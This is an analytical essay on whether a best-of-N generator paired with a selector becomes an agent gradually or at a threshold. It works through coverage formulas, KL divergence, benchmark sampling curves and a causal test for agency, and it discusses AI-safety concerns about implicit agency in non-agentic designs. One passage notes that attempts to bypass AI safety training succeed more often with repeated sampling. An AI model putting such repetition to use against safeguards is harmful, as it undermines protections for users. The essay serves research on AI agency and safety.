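# Does a generator with a selector become an agent gradually or at a threshold as selection pressure grows?

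## Generators, selectors and the positions in dispute

A generator is a process that proposes candidates, such as answers to a question, designs for a part or plans for a job. A selector is a process that scores candidates and passes on the best of them. The simplest way to combine the two is best-of-N, in which the generator draws N candidates independently and the pair outputs the one that scores highest. The selector makes no difference when N is 1, but when N is 1,000 the output may look nothing like what the generator usually produces. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a pair is ever an agent, meaning roughly a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. Those who think it can be one disagree about whether it becomes one gradually or at a threshold as selection gets stricter.

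This arrangement is common in AI. Iyengar (2026) says in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a standard way to make language models more accurate is to sample many candidate solutions and keep one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites an early case, AlphaCode, which wrote very large numbers of computer programs, filtered and grouped them by how they behaved, and submitted only a few.

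### One valve, ten plans

Suppose a valve is blocked and the generator has ten plans for opening it, exactly one of which works. The generator draws N plans uniformly at random, without taking the valve into account, and can draw the same plan more than once. A technician then tries each drawn plan on a test valve. The pair outputs the plan that opened the test valve or, if none did, one of the drawn plans at random.

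This is best-of-N with a binary score, 1 for a plan that worked and 0 for a plan that failed. Choosing at random when all N plans fail also fits the usual definition. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines best-of-N as returning a candidate with the maximum score and breaking ties uniformly, and N failures are an N-way tie at zero.

Each draw misses the working plan with probability 0.9, so all N draws miss it with probability 0.9^N. The pair therefore outputs the working plan with probability

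1 − 0.9^N.

Iyengar gives the general formula for coverage, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. It is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt is correct. For the valve, one draw gives 10% coverage. Ten draws give 65% rather than 100% because some of them repeat. Twenty-two draws pass 90%, and fifty reach 99.5%.

This is outcome-based selection, because the score records what happened when the technician tried the plan. The alternative is to score candidates by prediction. An experienced fitter might read the plans and guess which would work, or a reward model (a network trained to predict how well people would rate an output) might score them. A predicted score can be badly wrong about a plan that nobody has tried. A test valve can also mislead if it differs from the blocked one, but for now I assume that the two behave identically.

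### Why the question arises

A planner who understands valves would look at the blockage, work out which plan would clear it and name that plan. If the planner fails once in two hundred jobs, the generator and selector together fail about as often at N = 50, and an observer who saw only the outputs could not tell the pair from the planner. Yet nothing in the pair resembles planning, since the generator is in effect a ten-sided die and the selector is a spare valve and a rule.

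Some people propose using generator-selector pairs in place of agents. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts the "unitary agent", a single system that plans and acts for goals of its own, with an arrangement in which generative models produce diverse proposals, critics help to select a few of them, and separate systems carry out the chosen actions. Drexler's later essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, describes a similar arrangement in which some models draft alternative plans, others evaluate them, and people decide. Drexler's designs also include budgets, bounded tasks and monitoring, so bare best-of-N is only one part of them. It is the part that raises concern, because if heavy selection is enough to make an agent, a designer who keeps agents out of every component may still have built one by combining the components.

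A similar worry applies to attempts to build a single AI model that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls strictly non-agentic AI the safest form. This approach led to the design of a Predictor, which estimates the probability that statements are true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training procedures which optimise for downstream outcomes risk "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They therefore require that the effects of deployed predictions never influence which Predictor training produces. They grant that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the finished Predictor as part of an agentic system. Someone could have it score the ten valve plans and then act on the winner, and the dispute is over whether that arrangement counts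 as an agentic system.

Whether a generator with a selector becomes an agent gradually or at a threshold is still disputed. In 2026 Stewart Leland Jansen posted *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Jansen asked whether the forum had a generally accepted threshold at which optimisation stops being a description and becomes the work of an agent, or whether the distinction depends on the observer. Nobody offered a threshold. One reply called the exact boundary an open research question and suggested as a rough criterion that a thing is more optimiser-like the more reliably it reaches its target, regardless of starting conditions and obstacles. Jansen then leaned toward treating the matter as one of degree.

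The valve pair fits that criterion awkwardly. At N = 50 it nearly always ends at the working plan, whichever plans come up first, so it does very well on starting conditions. But suppose rust has changed the job and only an eleventh plan, which the generator never draws, would open the valve. Then no value of N helps because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, every output of best-of-N is something the generator had already sampled. The forum reply does not explain how to weigh the two halves of the criterion against each other.

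### Four answers

On a threshold account, a system is not an agent below some point and is one above it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a yes-or-no definition of this kind, in which an agent is a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. This definition depends on adaptation and not on the number of candidates, so someone who believes in a threshold need not think that the valve pair becomes an agent at a particular number of candidates, such as 23.

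On a continuum account, agency comes in degrees and no dividing point is special. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this goal" predicts its behaviour, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pair with two draws might then be a little more goal-directed than a pair with one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* lists the earlier definition's purely binary verdict as a limitation. The two accounts hardly come from rival schools, though, since Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

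A mixed account sets a minimum for agency and allows degrees above it. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and what Ferreira calls affective-conative inference, which means weighing what matters here and now in light of the system's commitments. A system that has all five at least in part is an agent, and it is more of one the more fully each is present. If any element is missing, the system is not an agent, however capable it is, so extra candidates alone could not make it one.

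The filter objection is the most absolute denial that a generator with a selector becomes an agent. It holds that choosing among given candidates, however many there are, is never the pursuit of a goal. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, supplies a version of the premise this objection needs by requiring an agent to pursue its objectives through multi-step planning and execution, "not just optimization". Bent's framework is a mixed account, with three minimum requirements and five graded dimensions above them. But the planning requirement alone excludes the valve pair, whether it makes fifty draws or fifty million, because the pair draws, tests and outputs without planning any sequence of steps.

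### Three questions that run together

Some of the disagreement among these positions arises because people are judging different systems. The generator alone produces the right plan one time in ten whatever N is, so selection does not change it. The selector alone produces no plans. Only the pair hits the target reliably, and the system could also be taken to include the people who wanted the valve open, built the test rig and wrote the rule.

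Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where its boundary lies. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. The thermostat *together with its designers* is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known of the change. The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional text model that has no wants and makes no long plans, and a script that runs its suggestions in bulk. The optimising happens in a growing set of programs around the model, while the model itself stays the same. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, draws a wider boundary around both the engine and the object it works on, which in the valve case would include the valve.

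*Decomposing Agency* (2024) lists four features that effective agents seem to need: goals, planning capacity, situational awareness and the capacity to implement a plan. It argues that separate components can supply them. In the valve example, the generator supplies the plans, the test valve supplies information about what works, and whoever goes to the blocked valve with a wrench carries out the plan. The nearest thing to a goal is the rule "output a plan that worked". Finding that no single part is an agent does not settle whether the whole is one.

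People also mean different things by "more selection". Raising N increases coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is good, but it does not improve the generator, lengthen the list of plans or make the test valve more accurate. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates coverage from identifiability, the ability to recognise a good candidate, and shows that more sampling can increase coverage without changing identifiability. The difference doesn't show in the valve example because its test is perfect, but in practice the gap can be very large. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar reports that one language model's coverage reached 98% with enough samples, while the accuracy of picking the most common answer stayed near 43%.

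Coverage itself can grow more slowly than the valve formula suggests, because the formula assumes a fixed one-in-ten chance of success, while real generators fail at some problems nearly every time. The model in question solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage, but the measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

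Selection pressure also grows with N. It is the distance between what the pair outputs and what the generator would output alone, and researchers often measure it with a statistic called KL divergence. So the claim that a pair "gains agency as N grows" could rest on coverage, on the reliability of the final output or on selection pressure, and these can diverge. None of them has an obvious kink in the valve example. The second draw adds nine percentage points to the chance of success and the fiftieth adds about 0.06, and the gain declines smoothly in between. If agency were the chance of success, most of it would arrive in the first couple of dozen draws.

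The last question is whether "agent" names a kind of thing, as "mammal" does, a degree of something, as "heavy" does, or a description that people adopt because it is useful. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that each of these four parts depends on a prior choice by the observer. This is clearest for goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the description "its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees", so something other than its behaviour has to explain why that goal is trivial. Likewise, the valve pair with a single draw achieves the goal "output some plan or other" every time.

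In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) reject this view because they think it makes agency a matter of perspective. They reserve genuine agency for the highest of three classes of information processing, so that agency is something to detect in a system. Bent avoids the dispute by using a new word, "agenticness", for the measurable features and leaving "agency" to philosophers.

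What could count as a threshold depends on whether "agent" names a kind or is a useful description. If it names a kind, there may be a fact about whether the valve pair ever becomes an agent, and at what point. If it is a useful description, the answer can vary with the purpose. Someone predicting which plan will come out at N = 50 does well to treat the pair as wanting the valve open, while a technician finding out why the pair failed will do better to think about the draws and the test valve.

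## How selection pressure grows with the number of candidates

Whether a generator with a selector becomes an agent gradually or suddenly depends partly on how selection pressure grows. If candidates never tie, selection pressure, measured as KL divergence, depends only on the number of candidates, N, and is easy to calculate.

A candidate's percentile u is the fraction of the generator's candidates that the selector scores lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, whatever the generator produces and whatever scale the selector uses. All N draws land below u with probability u^N, so the percentile of the best draw has probability density N·u^(N−1). With ten draws, the generator and selector together are ten times as likely as the generator alone to output a candidate from the very top of the range, and about a fiftieth as likely to output one near the median.

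The KL divergence is the average, over the pair's outputs, of the logarithm of that ratio. The logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u, and log u averages −1/N for the best of N draws, so

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The divergence is 0.19 nats at N = 2, 1.40 at N = 10 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Once N is large, each doubling adds about one bit, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 candidates adds about as much pressure as going from 10 to 20.

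The win rate is the chance that the pair's output beats one fresh draw from the generator. The fresh draw and the pair's N candidates make N + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the best, so the pair wins with probability N/(N+1). That is 91% at N = 10 and 99.9% at N = 1,000. The win rate rises by only 9 percentage points over that range, while the KL divergence quadruples.

| N | KL, no ties (nats) | Win rate, no ties | KL for the valve pair (nats) |
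|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.89 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 98% | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 2.30 |

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The valve pair's divergence is lower than the formula predicts because its generator has only ten plans. As N grows, the pair comes closer to always choosing the working plan, which the generator alone produces one time in ten, so the divergence can never exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats. Researchers commonly treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin with heads as the better outcome. The divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many flips the selector chooses from, but the formula exceeds that figure from N = 5 onward.

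We can see why by attaching a random serial number to every draw and using it to break ties. The formula is then exact for outputs together with their serial numbers. Removing the numbers cannot make the pair's outputs easier to tell apart from the generator's, so the divergence falls or stays the same. It falls very little when nearly all the draws are different. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the actual divergence is small when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

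Long passages of free text usually meet that condition, but short answers may not. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed a small language model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem, and found only about thirteen distinct answers on the median problem. So the pressure at N = 256 depends on whether differently worded solutions with the same final answer count as different outputs.

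### Optimisation in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed another measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of possible outcomes that are preferred at least as much as the one achieved. The score is 3 bits if that fraction is one in eight, and about 20 bits if it is one in a million.

The fraction depends on which distribution of outcomes it is measured against. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, uses a default distribution, meaning the outcomes expected if nobody acted or if someone took a default action. For a generator with a selector, the natural default is one unselected draw. The best of N draws then scores an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N nats, or 4.2 bits at N = 10 and 10.8 bits at N = 1,000. Each doubling again adds about one bit. However, a single draw averages 1.4 bits even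 with no selection, because no outcome can score below zero.

The two measures agree exactly for a slightly different procedure, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. The generator keeps drawing until a candidate reaches a fixed score. If each draw has probability w of reaching that score, the KL divergence is log(1/w), which in base 2 equals Yudkowsky's measure for an outcome that only just qualifies. The procedure takes 1/w draws on average, so ten bits require about a thousand draws and twenty bits about a million.

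Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. A fitter who names a one-in-a-million plan at the first attempt scores 20 bits, and so does a generator and selector that reach the same plan after a million draws. One commenter later separated "power", the improbability of the result, from "effort" or "pressure", which concerns the search behind it. The objection is serious if bits are supposed to measure agency, because the number of trials is what distinguishes the fitter's planning from the blind search.

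Yudkowsky called something an optimiser only if it scored highly and no better description avoided mentioning optimisation. A coin that always lands heads, for example, can be described without saying that it wants to. On his view, describing something as an optimiser is useful when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps leading to it. The valve pair meets that condition at N = 50, since nobody can predict which plans the generator will propose but nearly anyone can predict what kind of plan the selector will keep. However, the rule "draw fifty and keep one that works" gives the same prediction without mentioning optimisation.

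### Pressure between whole numbers

Selection begins when N goes from one candidate to two. Although N goes up in whole steps, a designer can introduce selection as gradually as they like, so this step need not be a threshold. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a selector that draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is its score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows without limit, the selector picks at random, and the pair's outputs follow the generator's distribution.

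Suppose the valve generator has drawn two plans, one that works and one that doesn't, with scores of 1 and 0. The selector picks the working plan about half the time at a very high temperature, 73% of the time at λ = 1, and 99.3% of the time at λ = 0.2. The temperature can also take any value in between. Beirami and colleagues' expression for the distribution of best-of-N outputs also allows fractional values of N, such as 1.5, although it is less obvious how to sample from the distribution in that case.

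So the whole-number steps of N are not themselves a threshold. There could still be one, because a quantity can rise smoothly and have abrupt effects, as when water heats continuously but boils at a particular temperature. A claim that the system becomes an agent at a threshold needs to identify something that changes abruptly as selection pressure rises. The most obvious possibility is what the generator and selector can find together.

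### The crossing at 1/p

When p is small, the coverage formula 1 − (1 − p)^N is approximately 1 − e^(−Np). For a one-in-a-million plan, coverage is 0.1% at N = 1,000, 9.5% at 100,000, 63% at a million and 99.995% at ten million. A designer who raised N tenfold at a time would almost never find the plan during the first several increases, and then would find it nearly every time.

The curve appears to have a threshold at N = 1/p only when N is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale it is steepest at the start, as it was for the valve. Even on the logarithmic scale the change is spread out, since going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many draws, whatever p is.

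Each plan also has its own crossing, at about ten draws for the one-in-ten valve plan and about a million for the one-in-a-million plan, so no single N marks the change for the generator and selector as a whole. Beirami and colleagues give an example with 200 possible outputs in which the best three have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. On a logarithmic scale, the KL divergence starts to level off and then climbs again near N = 1,000 and near N = 100,000, as the rarer outputs turn up. Someone who measured only between two of the climbs could easily conclude that more candidates would change nothing.

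### Pass/fail scores and sudden success

A scoring rule can also make gradual change look sudden. This argument comes up in the debate over "emergent" abilities, which language models seemed to acquire all at once as they grew. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes a crude model that shows how this works. If a problem takes k steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p^k. With ten steps, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the solve rate from 0.1% to 35%, while the average number of correct steps rises from five to nine.

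The same thing happens when N rises and the generator stays the same. Suppose a valve plan now has ten steps, the generator gets each step right half the time, and the selector keeps the plan with the most correct steps.

| N | Average correct steps in the output | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 8.7 | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 62% |

The middle and last columns describe the same outputs, but the middle column rises quickly and then slows, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply.

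The jump in the last column from 1% to 62% is real, and that column is the only one the owner cares about if nine correct steps leave the valve shut. But a steep success curve is poor evidence that anything in the pair has changed, since the generator draws in the same way and the selector applies the same rule at every N in the table.

### Measured curves

Real problems vary in difficulty, which slows the growth of coverage and smooths its curve over a whole benchmark. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from several language models. In the four cases that Bay and Yearick reanalysed, single-try accuracy ranged from 27% to 93%, and coverage at 10,000 tries ranged from 98% to 100%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used data from the same study to explain why improvement on single problems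 differs from the average over many. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance of missing fell exponentially with the number of tries, as 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts. Averaged over all the problems, the shortfall from full success followed a power law, which falls much more slowly.

The hardest problems explain the power law in the average. Problems with tiny values of p cross only at very large N, long after the easy ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law essentially when the distribution of p across problems has a power-law shape near zero. Bay and Yearick calculate that if the miss rate falls as N^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is four times as many when α is 1/2 and sixteen times as many when α is 1/4.

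The smoothing depends on the mix of problems. Attempts to bypass AI models' safety training also succeed more often with repetition, and against one model they succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so none was very resistant. A benchmark whose problems were all about equally hard would show something close to the single steep crossing.

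The effect of more samples also depends on training. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the negative log of the pass rate follows a power law in the number of samples, with a steeper slope for models trained with more compute. A better generator therefore starts with a higher pass rate and also gains more from multiplying N by a given factor.

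In more recent measurements on hard mathematics, the gains from extra candidates shrink early. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. A single run solved 29% on average, and 46% were solved in at least one of the 32 runs. Each doubling of N added less than the one before: 5.4 percentage points, then 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. Earlier work had suggested that coverage grows in proportion to log N, which would eventually take it to 100%, but here it grew more slowly. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

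Formal proof is a cleaner test of the number of candidates, because the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. The prover in *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solved 48 of 672 university competition problems with 32 tries each, 59 with 64 tries and 93 with 2,048. From 64 to 2,048 tries, each doubling added about seven problems on average. Success across the whole benchmark did not jump at a particular number of candidates in any of these cases.

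Forecasting such curves from small samples is unreliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that a miss rate can be the sum of two power-law terms, with one dominating at small N and the other at larger N. A fit to a few dozen tries captures only the first term. They got better predictions, which they checked against 10,000 real samples per problem, by estimating how difficulty varies across problems. Some apparent jumps may therefore be extrapolation errors.

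All of this assumes independent draws. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as repairing code after seeing an error. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested dependent attempts in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) by letting models submit answers many times within one run. Scores rose on all five benchmarks, by 6.4 to 17.3 percentage points. Those gains don't measure the effect of N alone, because a model that can see its previous answer no longer draws from the same distribution.

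### What the generator never proposes

A selector can only choose from what the generator proposes, so raising N doesn't help when p is zero, as with the eleventh valve plan. Bay and Yearick apply the same limit to a benchmark, where coverage approaches the share of problems with p above zero as the number of samples grows.

For language models the strict limit may rarely apply. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a language model gives some probability, however small, to any sequence of tokens that leads to the right answer. In practice, selection is limited to what a large but finite number of samples can reach. Selection could in principle solve a problem with p = 10⁻³⁰, but no one will ever be able to draw enough samples. A finite test also can't distinguish a very small p from zero. On any FrontierMath problem that GPT-5 failed 132 times, its true success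 rate could still be as high as about 2%.

A generator that seems unable to produce a correct output can sometimes do so when given more tries. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared an image generator with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. On 20 prompts, only the trained version produced a correct image within 128 tries. Given 1,024 tries, the untrained version succeeded on 10 of the 20, producing a correct image about once in several hundred tries. The automatic judges found no correct image for the other 10, though they miss some correct images.

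In other studies, the gap remained even at the largest number of samples tested. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested a model that writes formal specifications for programs, before and after reinforcement learning. With 256 tries per problem, the untrained version solved 85.7% of 300 problems, fewer than the trained version solved with 8 tries. Both versions failed on ten of the problems. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), three base models each made 64 attempts at physics problems built on 69 mechanisms, and for 3 of those mechanisms no model ever produced a correct answer. Reinforcement learning rarely helped with a mechanism that the base model had never got right. Some of the rare correct answers were right by coincidence, so a correct answer does not prove that the generator could apply the right method.

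Changing the generator can raise a limit that adding candidates would not. GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, solved 52% of one part of the same FrontierMath set and 42% of the other, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is about half of the 290 problems, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, a separate, harder set. Pairing each of these models in turn with the same selector, with N fixed at 32 candidates, would have made the pair far more capable.

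## The causal test: does the output adapt to its consequences?

Measures of selection pressure don't show whether the generator and selector would have produced a different output if a different output had worked. Kenton and colleagues show why this matters with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plug would, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and water would get past it. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

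By the paper's definition, the firm is an agent and the rock isn't, because the firm would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. The paper also describes experiments that could in principle show whether a given system meets the definition. They seem to show clearly that the valve pair is not an agent with one candidate but is an agent with two or more. But this answer depends on how the experimenter describes the pair.

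### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise (X is where it lands). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right.

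D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens in one round. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese probability q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds everything else fixed and checks whether another mechanism responds. If q drops to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch. The experimenter then draws a causal edge from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.

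A mechanism intervention applies to every round of a long series so that the mouse can learn, and the experimenter looks at the policy only once the mouse has finished adjusting. Moving the cheese in a single round after that would show nothing about agency, because the mouse would have no way of knowing that the cheese had moved. It would go right as before and usually miss the cheese.

Some of these edges point to a goal and others only to a means. The mouse also changes its policy when p changes, since on ice that usually carried it the wrong way it would do better to head left in order to land on the right. But it cares where it lands only because of the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues look for *terminal* edges. An edge from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

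- The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after the experimenter cuts W off from everything it directly affects.
- The mechanism of V stops responding after the experimenter cuts V off from everything it directly affects.

If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse lands, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the edge from the ice is not terminal. The edge from the cheese remains, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off. If instead the mouse's choice has no effect on where it lands, the mouse stops responding to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

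The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. For the mouse, D is a decision and U is a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. A system without terminal edges contains no agent.

### The valve pair passes at the second candidate

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss best-of-N, so the following applies their test but isn't one of their results. Let D be the plan that the pair outputs and U be whether that plan opens the blocked valve. The mechanism of U is which plan works, and the mechanism of D is the probability that the pair outputs each of the ten plans. The experimenter rebuilds both valves so that plan 7 works instead of plan 3, and runs the pair again. Rebuilding the test valve too gives the pair a chance to adapt.

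The working plan comes out with probability 1 − 0.9^N, and each of the other nine plans comes out with probability 0.9^N/9. The difference between these probabilities is 1 − 0.9^(N−1).

| N | Chance of plan 7 if it works | Chance of plan 7 if plan 3 works | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9% | 61 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.06% | 99.4 |

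At N = 1, rebuilding the valve doesn't change the output, so there is no edge and no agent. At N = 2, it does. If the experimenter rebuilds the valve so that it always opens or never opens, for example, all the candidates tie and each plan comes out 10% of the time. An edge therefore appears from the mechanism of U, the opening of the valve, to the mechanism of D, the output. The edge is also terminal, because nothing in the model depends on U and so there are no effects of U to cut off. The algorithm therefore labels the output a decision and the opening of the valve a utility.

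The result depends only on whether the two distributions differ, so a gap of 10 percentage points passes just as a gap of 99 does. The test is therefore a threshold account with the lowest possible threshold. Even the second candidate matters only because it makes selection possible. A soft selector with two draws and a temperature of 100, which picks almost at random, also passes because it outputs plan 7 about 10.05% of the time if the plan works and 10.00% if it doesn't.

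### Best responses and detectable differences

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under five assumptions. One is that every agent plays a best response, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility available. The best response for the valve is to output the working plan every time. The pair fails to output it 81% of the time at N = 2 and 0.5% at N = 50, and no finite N brings the failure rate to zero. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that "agent" is the right label for the pair.

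If the definition of "agent" required best responses, the pair would qualify only in the limit of infinite N, which puts the threshold at the opposite end of the scale from the second candidate. The procedure is more lenient because it draws an edge wherever a policy changes, for better or worse. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find every real decision but may label some other things as decisions too. The valve pair could be one of these false positives.

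*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a later definition that makes the required standard explicit. It defines an agent relative to a utility function and a chosen rule of rationality, which the system's policy must satisfy in every context. The paper mainly considers best response but allows other rules. If the rule requires the system to come within five percentage points of the best possible success rate whenever exactly one plan works, the valve pair meets it once there are at least 29 candidates (N ≥ 29). This is a real threshold in the number of candidates, but its position depends on the chosen margin of five percentage points.

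Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude trivial agents. Every system responds optimally to a utility function that rates all outcomes equally, so the generator alone counts as an agent with that utility. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two contexts, which again requires adaptation.

A year after *Discovering Agents*, some of the same researchers treated adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, how many changes in its environment it can cope with, and how many different goals it can take on. Regret can measure effectiveness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines it as the gap in utility between a system's policy and the best policy for the changed environment. When exactly one of the ten plans works, the valve pair's regret is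 its failure rate, 0.9^N, which falls smoothly as N grows. But increasing N doesn't widen the range of changes the pair can handle, because the pair can never switch to the eleventh plan.

Small differences are also hard to detect in practice. Suppose there are a million possible plans and one works. With two draws, a given plan comes out about twice in a million runs if it works and about once if it doesn't. Ten million runs under each condition would give roughly 20 appearances against 10, enough to suspect a difference. An experimenter who did only 1,000 runs at each N would almost certainly not see the working plan at N = 2. It would start to appear at an N of several thousand, with about five appearances at N = 5,000. The experimenter might well report a threshold there, though its position would depend on the number of runs.

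Someone who knows how the pair works can calculate the difference without running it, so the limit applies to experiments, not to the definition. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many rounds.

### The same pair with more variables

A more serious difficulty is that the verdict changes when the model includes more detail. The model so far has two object-level variables, the output and the opening of the valve. Suppose we add the drawn candidates and their results on the test valve. The mechanism of the output is now the rule that the selector applies to them, "output a plan that worked", and this rule stays the same whichever plan works.

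When the experimenter rebuilds the valves, the results change but the rule stays the same, so no edge points to the mechanism of the output. The mechanism of the test valve also changes, but it would change just as much if the selector ignored the results, so that edge isn't terminal. The detailed model therefore contains no agent at any N, although it describes the same die, spare valve and rule as the simpler model.

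Kenton and colleagues' own treatment of a similar case supports the simpler model. In an appendix they consider a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. They remove the first choice and reward from the graph, which replaces the influence that ran through them with a direct edge from the mechanism of the reward to the policy. They then merge the two rounds, and the algorithm is classified as an agent that optimises reward. The valve pair has the same structure, with the trials on the test valve as the first round and the output as the second.

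Critics have questioned whether there is any fact about which variables are mechanisms. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that a physical system doesn't come divided into mechanisms and object-level variables. A co-author replied that the paper's bandit appendix shows how a natural division arises in a repeated game. Roman Leventov argued that the division relies on policies changing slowly, between rounds, but a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event. MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the need to label the variables by hand.

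Leventov's point applies to the valve pair because the pair does all its adapting within one job. We can describe its policy as the probability that it outputs each plan, in which case the trials are a way of learning and the pair changes its policy from job to job. We can also describe the policy as the rule for handling candidates, which never changes, and the trials are then part of carrying it out. I see no experiment that would decide between these descriptions, since both predict the same outputs.

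Kenton and colleagues accept that labels depend on the choice of variables. For example, the decision is a thermometer's blueprint if the model includes the blueprint, and the thermometer itself otherwise. In the LessWrong discussion, however, one of them expected merging variables to change how many agents a model contains but not whether it contains any, and said there were no results on this yet. The valve pair looks like a counterexample, because merging its variables changes the number of agents from zero to one.

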